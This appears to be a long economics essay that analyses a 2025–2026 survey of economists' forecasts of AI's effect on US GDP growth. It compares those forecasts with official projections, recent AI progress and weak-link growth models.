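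The Forecasting Research Institute and its academic co-authors collected the answers between October 2025 and February 2026. They looked for economists who publish on AI, economists who study growth and technology, and well-known economists in any field. They searched for the specialists in publication databases, conference programmes and the staff lists of the top 100 economics institutions. For the well-known group, they invited all winners of the Nobel Prize in economics, all current and former members of the Clark Center's US panel, and 200 highly ranked authors at American institutions. AI company staff, AI policy researchers, superforecasters and members of the public also took the survey.

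Answering took about eight hours on average. The institute paid experts $100 an hour for five to ten hours of work and promised ten $500 prizes for the most insightful written reasoning. Each economist forecast average annual GDP growth over a five-year period, giving a median, a 10th percentile (a one-in-ten chance that growth is lower) and a 90th percentile (a one-in-ten chance that growth is higher). The screen showed a chart of past growth.

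The researchers then checked whether each person's answers were consistent. For example, they emailed people whose unconditional forecast lay outside the range of their own forecasts for slow, moderate and rapid AI progress, or whose growth forecasts fell outside −2% to 30%. Respondents could correct a mistake or keep their answer. If someone kept an unconditional forecast that contradicted their own scenario forecasts, the researchers dropped their answers on the topic. This reduced the number of economists behind the headline growth figures from 69 to 64.

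These checks left the economists' median at 2.5% for both periods. Across all the groups, the checks typically made growth forecasts slightly more conservative. An economist who forecast 35% growth would have received an email asking whether that was a mistake. If one or two economists lowered their forecasts in response, the median wouldn't change.

### What the economists forecast

| Economists' median answer | Latest figure | 2025–2029 | 2045–2049 |
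|---|---|---|---|
| GDP growth, 10th percentile | | 1.0% | 0.4% |
| GDP growth, median | 2.4% | 2.5% | 2.5% |
| GDP growth, 90th percentile | | 4.0% | 5.0% |
| TFP growth, median | 1.0% | 1.2% | 1.5% |
| Labour productivity growth, median | 1.9% | 2.0% | 2.5% |

For both periods, the middle half of the economists gave median forecasts between 2.0% and 3.0%.

On average, the economists gave a 39% chance to slow AI progress by 2030, 47% to moderate progress and 14% to rapid progress. Their median growth forecasts for 2025–2029 in those three cases were 2.0%, 2.6% and 3.3%. Weighting these by their chances gives the overall forecast of 2.5%. Because the three forecasts are close together, the overall figure depends little on opinions about AI progress. Moving ten points of probability from slow to rapid progress would raise it by only 0.13 percentage points.

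The same 2.5% is a bolder forecast for the late 2040s than for the late 2020s, because the economists expect the share of adults in the labour force to fall from 62.6% in early 2025 to 61% in 2030 and 58.3% in 2050. Nearly all growth would then have to come from higher output per hour, and they forecast labour productivity growth of 2.5%. By the formula in the first section, TFP growth of 1.5% would support labour productivity growth of about 2.25%, so the forecasts are roughly consistent.

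Economists' forecasts imply that income per person will keep growing at about its historical rate. The Congressional Budget Office, which makes nonpartisan economic projections for the US Congress, expects the population to grow by only 0.3% a year over the next decade (Fortune, 2026). If total output grows by 2.5% a year, output per person will grow by about 2.2%, compared with an average of 2% since 1870. On these numbers, the typical economist expects AI to keep the old trend going while the population ages, much as Jones suggests earlier inventions did.

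### Compared with official forecasts

Most official and private forecasters expect growth to slow from its past trend. Karger and colleagues compared their economists' median forecast for 2025–2029 with nine others, from bodies such as the Federal Reserve, the International Monetary Fund and Goldman Sachs. Eight of the nine are between 1.9% and 2.1%, and the other, from the White House's budget office, is 2.8%. For 2045–2049, the researchers found only two comparable forecasts, which were 1.3% and 1.6%.

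The Congressional Budget Office's (CBO) *The Budget and Economic Outlook* (2026) forecasts real growth of 2.2% in 2026 and an average of 1.8% a year from 2027 to 2036. The CBO expects generative AI to speed up productivity growth as more firms adopt it, but it also expects the labour supply to grow slowly as the population ages. The American Enterprise Institute puts the CBO's allowance for AI at only 0.1 percentage points of productivity growth a year, which is consistent with Fortune's report that AI would leave output about 1% higher by 2036.

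The Conference Board, a business research group, similarly forecasts average growth of 1.9% a year from 2025 to 2039, down from 2.4% since 2000, according to Axios' *The U.S. economy is slowing, but AI might stem the tide*. It expects ageing, tighter immigration policy and fiscal pressure to slow the economy, and investment and AI to make up part of the loss.

Official forecasts are therefore close to the 2.0% annual growth that the surveyed economists expect for 2025–2029 if AI progress is slow. Their overall forecast is half a percentage point higher, which is roughly the effect they expect from AI. After 25 years, an economy growing at 2.5% a year would be about 19% larger than one growing at 1.8%, the average in the Congressional Budget Office's outlook.

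The computer boom of the late 1990s, which raised TFP growth by about 0.65 percentage points, may be a better yardstick. Karger and colleagues estimate that the economists in their study expect an acceleration about half that size by 2030 and about equal to it by 2050. Measured from the latest TFP growth rate of 0.97%, the increases are 0.23 and 0.53 points, which is closer to a third and four fifths of the boom. The computer boom faded within about a decade, but the economists expect faster growth in the late 2040s. So the typical economist seems to expect AI to matter about as much as computers did at their best, but for longer. That would be a good result by ordinary standards, but it would leave growth at a quarter of even the lower threshold for an explosion.

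### The chance of growth above 10%

Medians hide minority views, so any expectation of explosive growth would show up only at the upper end of the forecasts. Karger and colleagues combined the economists' ranges in two ways, which gave quite different results for minority views.

For the ranges in the table above, the researchers took the median of all the 10th percentiles and the median of all the 90th percentiles. This gives a typical economist's range, 1.0% to 4.0% for 2025–2029, which outliers barely affect. The researchers also built a pooled distribution by fitting a bell curve to each economist's three figures and averaging the curves. This includes every economist's uncertainty, even that of outliers, so the range for the same years widens to 0.7% to 4.6%. The increase is small because differences between economists account for only about a sixth of the variance, and the rest comes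 from each economist's own uncertainty.

The economists' pooled distribution gives growth above 10% a year a probability of 0.0% for 2025–2029 and 0.9% for 2045–2049. It gives a 7.2% probability that the economy will shrink on average over 2045–2049, about eight times the probability of growth above 10% a year in that period.

The 0.9% estimate is uncertain, mainly because it relies on bell curves. The typical economist's median for 2045–2049 is 2.5%, with a 90th percentile of 5.0%. A bell curve through those two points puts the chance of growth above 10% at less than one in ten thousand, but the economist never gave that probability. Someone who sees an 8% chance of 30% growth, and otherwise expects an ordinary economy, could give the same three figures, because the 90th percentile doesn't depend on how high growth is in the top 8% of outcomes. Davidson's reading of an older survey had the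 same weakness, as described in the first section.

The answers support a weaker conclusion that doesn't depend on any curve. About three quarters of the economists put their 90th percentile for growth in 2045–2049 at 6.9% or lower, so each of them must give growth above 10% a chance of less than one in ten. The answers don't show whether they would put that chance at 5% or practically zero.

Very few people could also account for the 0.9%. The averages give some economists more weight than others, for reasons explained below, and the largest individual weight is about 6% of the total. One economist with that weight who saw a 15% chance of growth above 10% would produce the whole figure. So would six economists of equal weight who each saw a 10% chance.

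The survey also covered only 2025–2029 and 2045–2049, so it could miss a burst of growth between them. An economist who expected AI to cause a large level effect in the 2030s, with growth of 12% a year for a decade and then a return to 2.5%, would answer 2.5% for both periods. Even a five-year average can hide a short burst, since one year of 30% growth and four years of 2% growth average about 7%.

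I don't think these gaps hide a large group of economists who expect an explosion. Anyone who expected one to start soon and continue would have had to forecast high growth for the late 2040s, and few did. But the gaps could easily hide economists who give an explosion a chance of several per cent, and I wouldn't read 0.9% as the profession's considered estimate.

### Who answered

Karger and colleagues contacted 4,866 experts, including AI company staff and policy researchers, and 147 of them (3%) finished the survey. Ninety of those who finished were economists, and the researchers kept 69 of them after checking credentials. A much larger share of superforecasters took part, 38 of the 54 invited.

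The economists who took part differed from those who received an invitation.

| Characteristic | Took part | Everyone invited |
|---|---|---|
| 21 or more years of experience | 26% | 57% |
| Fewer than 1,000 citations | 42% | 25% |
| 10,000 or more citations | 10% | 26% |
| Based in North America | 35% | 55% |
| From the "well-known" group | 3% | 11% |

The last row represents two people. Karger and colleagues describe their sample as "69 leading economists", which is generous, because an economist with a doctorate and a relevant publication needed only 300 citations or a post at one of the top 100 institutions to qualify as a specialist. The pay, $100 an hour for eight hours, was probably more attractive to junior researchers than to Nobel laureates. The survey complements the Clark Center polls, which include famous economists but don't collect numerical forecasts, whereas Karger and colleagues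 collected forecasts from a sample with almost no famous economists.

To correct for this, the researchers weighted the responses so that the group matched the invited economists on years of experience and continent. The largest weight is about 13 times the smallest. Weighting left the unconditional medians at 2.5% for both periods but lowered the forecasts that assume rapid AI progress by up to half a percentage point, which suggests that the more experienced and American economists were more cautious about growth than the rest. It also lowered the forecast for labour force participation in 2050 from 60.0% to 58.3%, so these economists don't expect less change on every measure.

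Weighting can't correct for differences of opinion unrelated to age or location. Economists who spend a working day on a survey about AI may well consider AI more important than those who ignored the invitation. If so, the profession as a whole would expect a smaller effect than the sample does. But the bias could also run the other way, for instance if economists who think current forecasts are absurdly high were especially keen to respond.

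I doubt that the 2.5% median depends much on which economists responded. AI experts, superforecasters and the public all gave medians of 2.4% or 2.5% for 2025–2029, and it would be strange if the economists who declined differed more from their colleagues than the general public does. However, the groups may have agreed because they all saw the same chart of past growth. Karger and colleagues themselves raise the possibility that people anchored on it, starting from the chart and adjusting too little.

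As a partial check, in February 2026 the institute put a shortened version of the questions to its Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), a group of experts who answer repeated surveys over several years. The LEAP economists specialise in AI and are more senior than those in the main sample. The panel began with 68 economists, 54 of them professors, with a median of 2,200 citations. Fifty-four economists answered the February questions. Their median growth forecast was again 2.5% for 2025–2029, and it was 3.0% for 2045–2049. Their 90th percentiles were 5.0% and 5.7%, somewhat above those of the main sample.

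The typical LEAP economist also gave rapid AI progress by 2030 a 20% chance instead of 10%, but this hardly changed the growth forecasts. So the 2.5% forecast doesn't depend on one group of 64 people or on a low opinion of AI's prospects. But the same institute ran both surveys with much the same questions, so the comparison can't rule out a problem with the questions. And with 54 people, the tails are as uncertain as before.

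### Earlier surveys and the record of long-run forecasts

Before this, economists had rarely answered questions about growth several decades ahead. The main earlier attempt came from climate research, where long-run growth matters because richer economies may emit more carbon. *Uncertainty in forecasts of long-run economic growth* (Christensen, Gillingham and Nordhaus, 2018) combined a survey of experts with a statistical analysis of past growth. Davidson used this survey when he looked for expert opinion.

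The researchers asked 16 economists about growth in income per person from 2010 to 2050 and from 2010 to 2100, for the world, the United States, China and three groups of countries by income. According to ScienceBlog's *We may be underestimating future economic growth, and its potential climate effects*, the study forecast growth of 2.1% a year to 2100, with a standard deviation of 1.1 points. The researchers presented this as a wide range, which it was for their purpose. People in 2100 would be about 2.4 times as rich as in 2010 if growth were one standard deviation below the forecast, and about 17 times as rich if it were one standard deviation above.

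This range leaves very little room for explosive growth. On a bell curve with those figures, average growth above 5% has a probability of about 0.4%, and the probability of 30% is practically zero. The two surveys don't measure the same thing, since an average over 90 years varies much less than an average over five. Still, the central forecast in 2018 was about the same as the roughly 2.2% growth per person implied by the answers to Karger and colleagues. Economists' best guess seems to have changed very little over eight years and several generations of AI models.

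Newer work on the long run consists mostly of model projections, which are more pessimistic. Liu and McKibbin (2025) reviewed such studies in *Long-Term Projections of the World Economy* and found general agreement that growth in world output per person will keep slowing in the coming decades. The economists in the survey look fairly optimistic compared with these projections and the official US forecasts.

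Past long-run growth forecasts have been too high more often than not. *The Growth Forecast Puzzle*, by Kose, Ohnsorge and Sugawara, examines professional forecasts for 38 countries made between 1998 and 2018. Forecasts six to ten years ahead exceeded actual growth by 1.2 percentage points on average, a larger error than for forecasts three years ahead. Morikawa (2020) found that most Japanese economics researchers who forecast their country's ten-year growth in 2006 and 2007 also overestimated it.

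Given that record, a cautious reader would lower the 2.5% slightly. But both studies cover the 2008 financial crisis, and missing a crisis is weak evidence about whether forecasters would foresee a technological break. Kose and colleagues have a more relevant finding, that long-run forecasts tend to rise after several years of strong growth and fall after weak years. Forecasters who behave this way will usually be late to notice a change in the trend in either direction. If growth did begin to accelerate, long-run forecasts would probably stay near 2.5% until the acceleration had appeared in several years of data.

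## What economists forecast if AI surpasses people at most tasks

Karger and colleagues collected economists' separate growth forecasts for slow, moderate and rapid AI progress. These show more clearly what economists expect from very powerful AI than the overall forecast of 2.5%, which mostly reflects futures without it. In the rapid scenario, AI surpasses people at most cognitive and physical tasks by the end of 2030. The economists' median forecast in that scenario was growth of 3.5% a year in 2045–2049, only slightly above their 3.3% for 2025–2029.

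### The three scenarios

Respondents read several paragraphs on each scenario. These are some of the main clauses.

| | Slow | Moderate | Rapid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Research | AI reviews the literature like a capable PhD student but rarely solves hard problems | Automated labs with human assistants improve solar cells and fusion parts | Autonomous researchers finish years of work in days, weeks or months and create game-changing technologies |
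| Software | AI handles half of the freelance jobs that take an expert a day | AI handles almost all freelance jobs of up to five days | No human freelancer can outperform AI |
| Management | AI resolves most customer complaints | AI runs projects lasting several days, including suppliers and budgets | AI runs a publisher or film studio like a highly competent chief executive |
| Driving | No car can drive everywhere a person can | Robotaxis go wherever a human driver can | Robotaxis are 99.9% safer than human drivers and also go off-road |
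| Housework | Robots load dishwashers in some modern homes, slowly and with occasional help | Robots do it in any US home as fast as most people | Robots do it in any home in the world, faster than most people, and fix the plumbing too |

A capability counts only if the computing costs no more than a 2025 professional would earn in the same time and the AI system is about as reliable as people who do the job for a living. A system that costs as much as the professional would meet this standard without saving an employer money.

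The scenarios cover only what AI can do, so the rapid scenario could come true even if every government banned robotaxis. A growth forecast for that scenario therefore combines a judgement about how widely people would use such AI with one about how much that use would add to output.

The economists disagreed widely about how likely each scenario is, most of all about slow progress. The middle half of their estimates ranged from 17% to 60% for slow progress and from 7% to 20% for rapid progress, which had a median estimate of 10%.

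Karger and colleagues asked respondents to imagine a panel of experts voting at the end of 2030 on which scenario best matched the world, and to give the chance that each scenario would win the most votes. If AI outdid everyone at desk work but robots still struggled to load a dishwasher, many panellists would probably choose "moderate". The 14% is therefore not the economists' probability that AI will surpass people at cognitive work, which could be a good deal higher.

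### Growth in each scenario

| Economists' median growth forecast | Average probability | 2025–2029 | 2045–2049 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow | 38.6% | 2.0% | 2.0% |
| Moderate | 47.4% | 2.6% | 2.8% |
| Rapid | 14.0% | 3.3% | 3.5% |
| Overall forecast | | 2.5% | 2.5% |

The paper's abstract gives a higher figure for the rapid scenario, "around 4%", which is the 2045–2049 median for economists and AI experts together. The combined median is higher than the economists' 3.5% because the AI experts, who work at AI companies or on AI policy, had a median of 5.3%.

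The American economy has grown this fast before, averaging 4.06% a year from 1951 to 1973. Karger and colleagues note that the last ten-year period with average growth above 3.5% was 1992–2001. Chivers (2026), in *Expert survey sees higher GDP growth, job losses from AI*, wrote that the fastest scenarios would take growth to levels not seen since the Second World War, but that description overstates the median forecast. But the population grew faster during the postwar boom than it does now, so 3.5% growth today could raise output per person faster than the boom did.

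By 2050 the economy would be 25% larger than under the economists' overall forecast. Karger and colleagues calculate this by drawing a straight line between the growth rates for the two periods, so the figure would not reflect any surge in the 2030s.

The typical economist gave a wide range for growth in 2045–2049 under rapid AI progress, with a 10th percentile of 1.0% and a 90th percentile of 7.0%. About a quarter put their 90th percentile at 10% or higher, so they see at least a one-in-ten chance of growth above the lower threshold for an explosion if AI gets this good. In the pooled distribution, which relies on the bell curves described earlier, that chance is 5.0%, and the chance that the economy shrinks is 4.4%. Multiplying the 5.0% by the 14% probability of rapid progress gives 0.7%, which is most of the 0.9% chance of growth above that threshold in the overall forecast.

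The more senior economists on the LEAP panel gave similar answers in February 2026. Their median forecasts for the rapid scenario were 3.0% for 2025–2029 and 4.0% for 2045–2049, with a 90th percentile of 7.1% for the later period.

### Why the overall forecast stays near 2.5%

Written out, the weighted average behind the overall forecast for 2025–2029 is

0.386 × 2.0% + 0.474 × 2.6% + 0.14 × 3.3% ≈ 2.5%

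If the same economists kept their probabilities but expected 30% growth in the rapid scenario, that scenario's contribution to the weighted forecast would rise from about half a percentage point to 4.2 points, and the forecast would be about 6.2%. If they expected 10% growth, the forecast would be 3.4%. The actual forecast is modest mainly because the economists expect modest growth even if AI progress is rapid.

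The sum is only approximate because it combines medians in a way that is exact only for averages. As shown earlier, a small chance of 30% growth raises an economist's average forecast a lot but barely changes the median. The calculation also mixes different people's forecasts, since the economist with the median forecast for slow progress may not be the one with the median forecast for rapid progress.

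Karger and colleagues used the same weighted sum to look for inconsistent answers, but they queried a respondent only if the sum differed from the overall forecast by more than five times that forecast. Someone who forecast 2.5% growth overall and 30% in the rapid scenario, with a 14% probability for that scenario, would have passed. Because an economist could forecast 30% for the rapid scenario without changing the overall median much, the rapid-scenario forecasts are the best evidence about whether economists expect an explosion.

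### Is 3.5% too low for machines this capable?

The growth models described earlier imply growth well above 3.5%. If machines could do all work, today's ratio of output to capital would give growth of about 8% a year before subtracting wear and tear, even with no technical progress. The rapid scenario also includes rapid technical progress, because AI does years of research in months. Yet the economists' median forecast for TFP growth is 2.0% in 2025–2029 and 2.5% in 2045–2049, compared with 1.0% now. If research effort rose tenfold, TFP growth would roughly triple at first, even if extra researchers got in each other's way so much that λ was only 0.5.

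Other forecasts make the economists' answers look low too. *Forecasts of AI & Economic Growth* (Cunningham, 2025) lists a March 2023 Goldman Sachs forecast that AI would add 1.5 percentage points to annual growth. Goldman assumed that AI would replace only 7% of American workers and assist another 63%. The surveyed economists expect growth to be 1.3 to 1.5 points higher in the rapid scenario than in the slow one, so by this comparison they expect no more from AI that outdoes people at most tasks than Goldman expected from a much weaker technology.

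Some models predict far larger effects. Potlogea and Ho (2025), in *AI and explosive growth redux*, report that Epoch AI's model of automation produced surges in growth more easily than expected. In Korinek and colleagues' extreme scenario, growth reaches 15% a year by 2030 even though AI does only about half of today's cognitive work. AI Frontiers' *The Quadrillion-Dollar Disagreement on AI and the Economy* (2026) reports that published forecasts of AI's addition to annual growth over the next decade range from 0.1% to 30%.

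The objection is weaker against the 3.3% forecast for 2025–2029 than against the 3.5% forecast for 2045–2049. The rapid scenario describes AI at the end of 2030, about a year after the first forecast period ends, so AI would not yet have all those abilities during that period. By the late 2040s, the economy would have had such AI for at least 14 years.

Economists can defend even the later forecast if people use AI much less than they could. In the model of Korinek and colleagues, AI performs half of cognitive work. In the rapid scenario, the surveyed economists expect generative AI only to assist with 24% of work hours by 2030 and 62% by 2050. They often cite slow adoption in their written reasons, which a later section covers. The blogger at Bayesian Investor disagreed with the typical respondent's forecasts for 2030 and thought the disagreement was probably mainly about the speed of adoption.

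Respondents may also have pictured a weaker AI than the text describes. Karger and colleagues found that those who departed from the scenarios' wording usually assumed faster progress in cognitive work and slower progress in robotics. Respondents who accepted the rapid scenario could also have pictured anything from AI that barely qualified to something far stronger.

In the rapid scenario, the economists' median forecast is that workers will receive 45% of business output in 2050, down from 55% now. The other 55% would go to owners of capital and other claimants, so the exponent a from the first section would be at most about 0.55. Adding one third for λ/β gives at most about 0.88, which is less than the 1 needed for an explosion, so their growth forecast is reasonably consistent with their wage forecast. It is harder to explain why people would still earn nearly half of all income two decades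 after machines became better than them at most tasks. One possible explanation is that the remaining tasks would be scarce and well paid.

### Did the chart hold the forecasts down?

Anchoring on the chart of past growth, which Karger and colleagues suggest as a possible bias, is another explanation for the low numbers.

Some of the other answers look like anchoring. The economists' median forecast for household income in the rapid scenario is $100,000 in 2050, only 24% above its 2023 level after inflation. Their growth forecasts imply that total output would more than double over about the same period. The gap could reflect rising inequality, or respondents may have extended each chart separately without checking whether the results were consistent.

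Other answers were far from the values in the charts. In the rapid scenario, the economists expect the share of adults in the labour force to fall from 62.6% to 55% by 2050, although it hasn't been below 60% since the 1960s. They expect the richest tenth of households to own 80% of wealth, a share last seen in 1939. Economists willing to forecast changes that large could have forecast 10% growth if they had expected it. Anchoring may have lowered the growth forecast by a percentage point or two, but it probably doesn't explain the whole gap between 3.5% and 30%. Running the survey without the charts would test this directly.

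The emails asking respondents to reconsider unusual answers made little difference. Before the emails and the removal of inconsistent answers, the economists' median forecast for the rapid scenario was 3.5% for both periods.

Economists who expect rapid AI progress don't typically forecast explosive growth, so doubt about powerful AI doesn't seem to explain the low forecasts. Karger and colleagues split the economists by the probability they gave the rapid scenario. For 2025–2029, those who gave it an above-median probability forecast 3.3% growth in that scenario, slightly less than the 3.5% forecast by the rest. For 2045–2049, they forecast noticeably more than the rest, 4.0% against 3.3%.

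The economists differed more clearly in what they expected to happen to workers. Sixteen of 66 forecast growth of at least 5% a year for 2025–2029 in the rapid scenario. This group's median forecast for labour force participation in 2050 was 46.6%, compared with 58% among the others. The economists who forecast fast growth also tended to expect AI to replace people on a large scale, as the growth models would suggest. The size of the gap is uncertain because the 46.6% median is based on forecasts from only 15 economists.

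### The rapid scenario and AI in December 2026

*Economists on AI and economic growth and employment*, a post on the widely read economics blog Marginal Revolution, predicted that the survey's estimates would be the best available for some time. Thinking Aides' *Groupthink* praised the researchers' openness about their methods but criticised the scenarios as too optimistic. AI progress since the survey closed in February 2026 has weakened that criticism more for research and software than for robots.

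In mathematics, AI has arguably gone beyond the rapid scenario. In *Quantifying the mathocalypse* (December 2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, djbinder counted 32 of the 100 most-discussed open problems as resolved in six months during a wave of AI results, more than from 1992 to 2025. AI can also do some scientific work very cheaply. In *TheoPhysEval* (October 2026), Chandra and colleagues gave OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra 50 unpublished calculations in theoretical physics, each typically a day's work or less for a world expert. It got 49 right, at an average cost of under $3 per calculation.

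Other results would fail the scenario's cost test. *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (Anthropic, July 2026) describes how the company's model found a serious attack on a proposed digital signature scheme that had survived two years of expert review. The work took 60 hours and cost about $100,000, far more than a cryptographer earns in that time. The scenario's examples of game-changing technologies are also cancer cures and new materials for storing energy, which need laboratory work. According to UA.News, about 11% of the proteins that OpenAI's models designed in November 2026 bound to their targets, which is useful for drug discovery but far from a cure.

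Progress in software is somewhere between the moderate and rapid scenarios. The strongest models often complete jobs that would take a skilled programmer a day or more, which already meets or exceeds what the slow scenario describes for 2030. Infobae reported in October 2026 that Claude wrote over 90% of Anthropic's code contributions in September. But the company's engineers still direct and review the work, so people have not become redundant, which the rapid scenario implies they would.

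Driving and housework lag far behind. Fortune reported in November 2026 that Waymo's driverless cars had 82% fewer injury crashes than comparable human drivers over more than 270 million miles. That is about one crash for every six by human drivers, compared with one for every thousand if the cars were 99.9% safer. The cars also can't yet go everywhere a person can, because California barred them from freeways that month after several drove into a construction closure. In *Can language models drive a humanoid robot?* (November 2026), Artificial Analysis tested language models on ten tasks with a simulated humanoid. The best model succeeded in 61 of 100 attempts, well short of doing housework better than most people.

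A panel voting today might well choose "moderate", because progress in research is close to the rapid scenario while progress in robotics is close to the slow one. But four years remain until the end of 2030, and the typical LEAP economist already gave rapid progress a 20% probability in February, before most of these results. Even if economists now raised that probability to 50%, their overall growth forecast for 2025–2029 would be only about 2.8%, assuming they kept their forecasts for each scenario.

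## Tasks that resist automation as a limit on growth

The typical economist in the Karger survey forecasts growth of only 3.5% a year even if AI surpasses people at most tasks. The most developed theory behind such a low figure is that the tasks machines still can't do would hold back everything else. If that is right, how good AI becomes at the tasks it can do matters much less.

### Baumol's cost disease

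The economist William Baumol observed in 1967 that industries with fast productivity growth often shrink as a share of the economy. Farming's share of GDP, for example, has been falling toward zero because rising productivity made food cheap and people didn't eat enough extra food to make up for the lower price. Spending has moved to services whose productivity rises slowly, such as teaching and nursing. Economists call this pattern Baumol's cost disease.

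Total growth slows when spending shifts toward slow-growing industries, because an economy's growth rate is roughly the average of its industries' growth rates, weighted by how much people spend on each. Suppose half of spending goes to industries growing at 10% a year and half to industries growing at 1%. Total growth is 5.5%. If the fast-growing industries' share of spending falls to a tenth, total growth falls to 1.9%, even though each industry is growing as quickly as before.

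Jones and Tonetti (2026) point out in *Past Automation and Future A.I.* that the same thing seems to have happened to computers. A chip now holds about 50 million times as many transistors as one from the 1970s. But the share of US business income that goes to computers rose only from about 3.7% to 4.3% in the late 1990s, and it has since fallen to 3.0%.

### What unlimited automation is worth

A standard formula makes the argument precise:

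Y = (s X^r + (1−s) Z^r)^(1/r)

Y is total output, X is the output of the automated tasks, and Z is the output of the tasks that people still do. If X and Z both start at 1, s is the initial share of spending on the automated tasks. r sets how easily one kind of task can replace the other, and the elasticity of substitution equals 1/(1−r).

When r = −1, the elasticity of substitution is 0.5 and the formula becomes Y = 1/(s/X + (1−s)/Z). Now suppose Z stays at 1 while machines produce more and more X.

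| Output of automated tasks (X) | Total output if s = 0.5 | Automated tasks' share of spending if s = 0.5 | Total output if s = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 50% | 1 |
| 2 | 1.3 | 33% | 1.8 |
| 10 | 1.8 | 9% | 5.3 |
| 100 | 1.98 | 1% | 9.2 |
| Unlimited | 2 | 0% | 10 |

If machines take over half of the economy and become infinitely productive at it, total output only doubles. The automated half's share of spending falls to almost nothing, an effect known as Baumol's cost disease. If machines take over nine tenths of the economy, output rises tenfold and then stops growing, because the last tenth still depends on people.

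Even if tasks that resist automation limit the level of output, growth can be very fast until output reaches that limit. A doubling of output over 25 years adds about 2.8% a year to growth, while a tenfold rise adds nearly 10% a year over 25 years and about 26% a year over ten. The weak-link argument therefore rules out a growth explosion only if machines take over a modest share of the economy, or a large share slowly.

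An elasticity above 1 reverses the result. With r = 0.5 (an elasticity of 2) and s = 0.5, a hundredfold rise in X raises output about thirtyfold, and output has no ceiling. The automated tasks' share of spending rises to 91% instead of falling to 1%. Even if people did nothing, output would still be a quarter of X, so production would not require the human tasks. That is why an elasticity above 1 was enough for the accumulation argument in the first section.

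Aghion and colleagues think an elasticity below 1 is the natural assumption. They reason that if machines could easily stand in for researchers, ordinary investment in equipment would make growth explode even without new automation, and this has not happened.

Jones and Tonetti derive a formula for the gain from unlimited automation at any elasticity. The table applies it to several shares of the economy, with elasticities from 0.2 to 0.75. Each entry is total output as a multiple of its starting level.

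| Infinitely productive machines take over | Elasticity 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.75 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Software (2% of the economy) | 1.005 | 1.009 | 1.02 | 1.06 |
| One third of the economy | 1.11 | 1.19 | 1.5 | 3.4 |
| Half | 1.19 | 1.35 | 2 | 8 |
| Nine tenths | 1.8 | 2.7 | 10 | 1,000 |

Jones and Tonetti use the second row for cognitive work, which they assume makes up half of all labour and therefore a third of GDP. Jones's own article, described in the first section, gives a 19% gain from automating all cognitive work, which matches the third row at an elasticity of 0.2. At an elasticity of 0.5, the gain in that row would be 100%.

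These calculations hold everything else fixed, including the number of people doing the remaining tasks. That is a strong assumption, because people who no longer do cognitive work could move to those tasks. If they all did, and worked as well as the people already there, the gain from automating a third of the economy at an elasticity of 0.3 would be about 48% instead of 19%. Retraining lawyers as electricians would be difficult, so the true figure is probably in between.

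### Automation that never quite finishes

Aghion and colleagues examine what happens as the share of tasks that machines can do rises. In their main example, machines take over a constant percentage of the remaining human tasks every year, so the automated share approaches 100% without ever reaching it.

Growth settles at a steady rate rather than accelerating, and in the simulation that rate is 2% a year. Capital's share of income also levels off, at about one third, so workers still earn the other two thirds even when machines do nearly all tasks.

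In this model, each newly automated task adds to machines' share of the economy, but machine-made output also becomes cheaper, which reduces that share, and the two effects cancel out. Meanwhile, workers concentrate on fewer and fewer tasks. When people do half as many tasks, twice as many workers are available for each task, and this produces the steady growth.

The example changes how to read the first section's condition for an explosion, a + λ/β > 1, because that condition assumes an elasticity of exactly 1. Under that assumption, the exponent a rises in step with the share of tasks that machines do. If the elasticity is below 1, machines can do 95% of tasks while a stays near one third. Sceptics can therefore expect ordinary growth even if almost all tasks are automated.

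Aghion and colleagues apply the same reasoning to research. If machines take over a fixed share of research tasks, the human researchers who do the rest soon limit the flow of new ideas. Under the usual assumption about how hard ideas are to find, this automation raises the level of output but not its long-run growth rate.

But the two forces balance only under particular conditions. According to a footnote in the paper, if machines take over tasks fast enough relative to the economy's investment rate, capital's share rises to 100% and the model becomes Y = AK. In other examples in the paper, growth speeds up while capital's share stays constant. The paper also states that economists did not know enough about how automation proceeds to choose among these cases.

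### Jones and Tonetti's forecast

Jones and Tonetti tried to fill that gap with data. They needed to know how much of the economy's work had moved to machines in each decade, which no statistical office records. For this "heroic measurement", as they call it, they had ChatGPT's Deep Research tool list essential tasks for the US private business sector and for five industries, then estimate how far firms had automated each task in each period.

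By these estimates, machines did 33% of the tasks in US private business in 1950, 55% in 1975, 72% in 2000 and 81% in 2023. They took over about 1.7% of the remaining human tasks each year. Machines' productivity on the tasks they already did grew at least 3.6 percentage points a year faster than people's productivity.

Jones and Tonetti then calculated that if automation had stopped in 1950 while existing machines kept improving, at least 87% of the TFP growth since then would not have happened. Better machines for already automated tasks soon stop helping, as in the table of unlimited automation, so most of the growth came from automating new tasks.

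The measurement is sensitive to errors in ChatGPT's estimate of the pace of automation. If ChatGPT overstated that pace by a factor of two, the machines' advantage falls from 3.6 points to 0.1, which is too small to explain much growth.

Jones and Tonetti set the elasticity at 0.3, drawing mostly on evidence about how easily capital and labour replace each other. Sebastian Gechert and co-authors review that literature and argue for an average of 0.3, while two other studies find values of 0.4 to 0.5 and 0.5 to 0.7. Jones and Tonetti treat these figures as upper limits because such estimates include some of the effect of firms switching tasks from people to machines.

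They put these numbers into a model of the future that contains the feedback loop from the first section, but in which better machines also take over more tasks. They run two versions of the model.

In the first version, AI continues the pattern of private business since 1950. Growth in income per person rises from 2% a year to only 2.5% by 2075, and people in 2060 are 13% richer than they would be if growth had stayed constant. Jones and Tonetti try three assumptions about the last tasks: that machines eventually do all of them, that machines never do 3% of them, and that the human share shrinks toward zero without reaching it. For 75 years the three paths look the same. After that, growth explodes in the first case and falls to 0.5% a year in the second, the rate at which they assume people get better at their work. In the third case, growth rises slowly toward a long-run rate of 19% a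 year.

That last figure assumes population growth of 1% a year. With the 0.3% that the Congressional Budget Office expects for the next decade, the same formula gives a long-run rate of about 6%.

In the second version, machines in every industry improve as fast as they did in computer manufacturing, where their advantage over people grew by 9.5 points a year. Growth starts at 4.2%, passes 6% by 2030 and is close to 10% by 2040. Income becomes infinite before 2060 unless some essential tasks always need people. In newer results, from slides Jones presented in May 2026, growth in this version reaches 13%. Bayesian Investor's *Weak Links and Limits to Economic Growth* (2026) dates that rate to 2040.

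In the best-known weak-link model, growth explodes in one version and barely changes from about 2% for decades in the other, depending on how fast machines improve. The surveyed economists forecast 3.5% growth for the late 2040s in a scenario where AI breaks with past trends, but their figure is much closer to the version in which AI continues those trends.

Jones seems to hold a similar view. In the abstract of his article, he writes that it is "distinctly possible" that AI will speed up growth, but that the large gains cannot come until machines have taken over the vast majority of the weak links.

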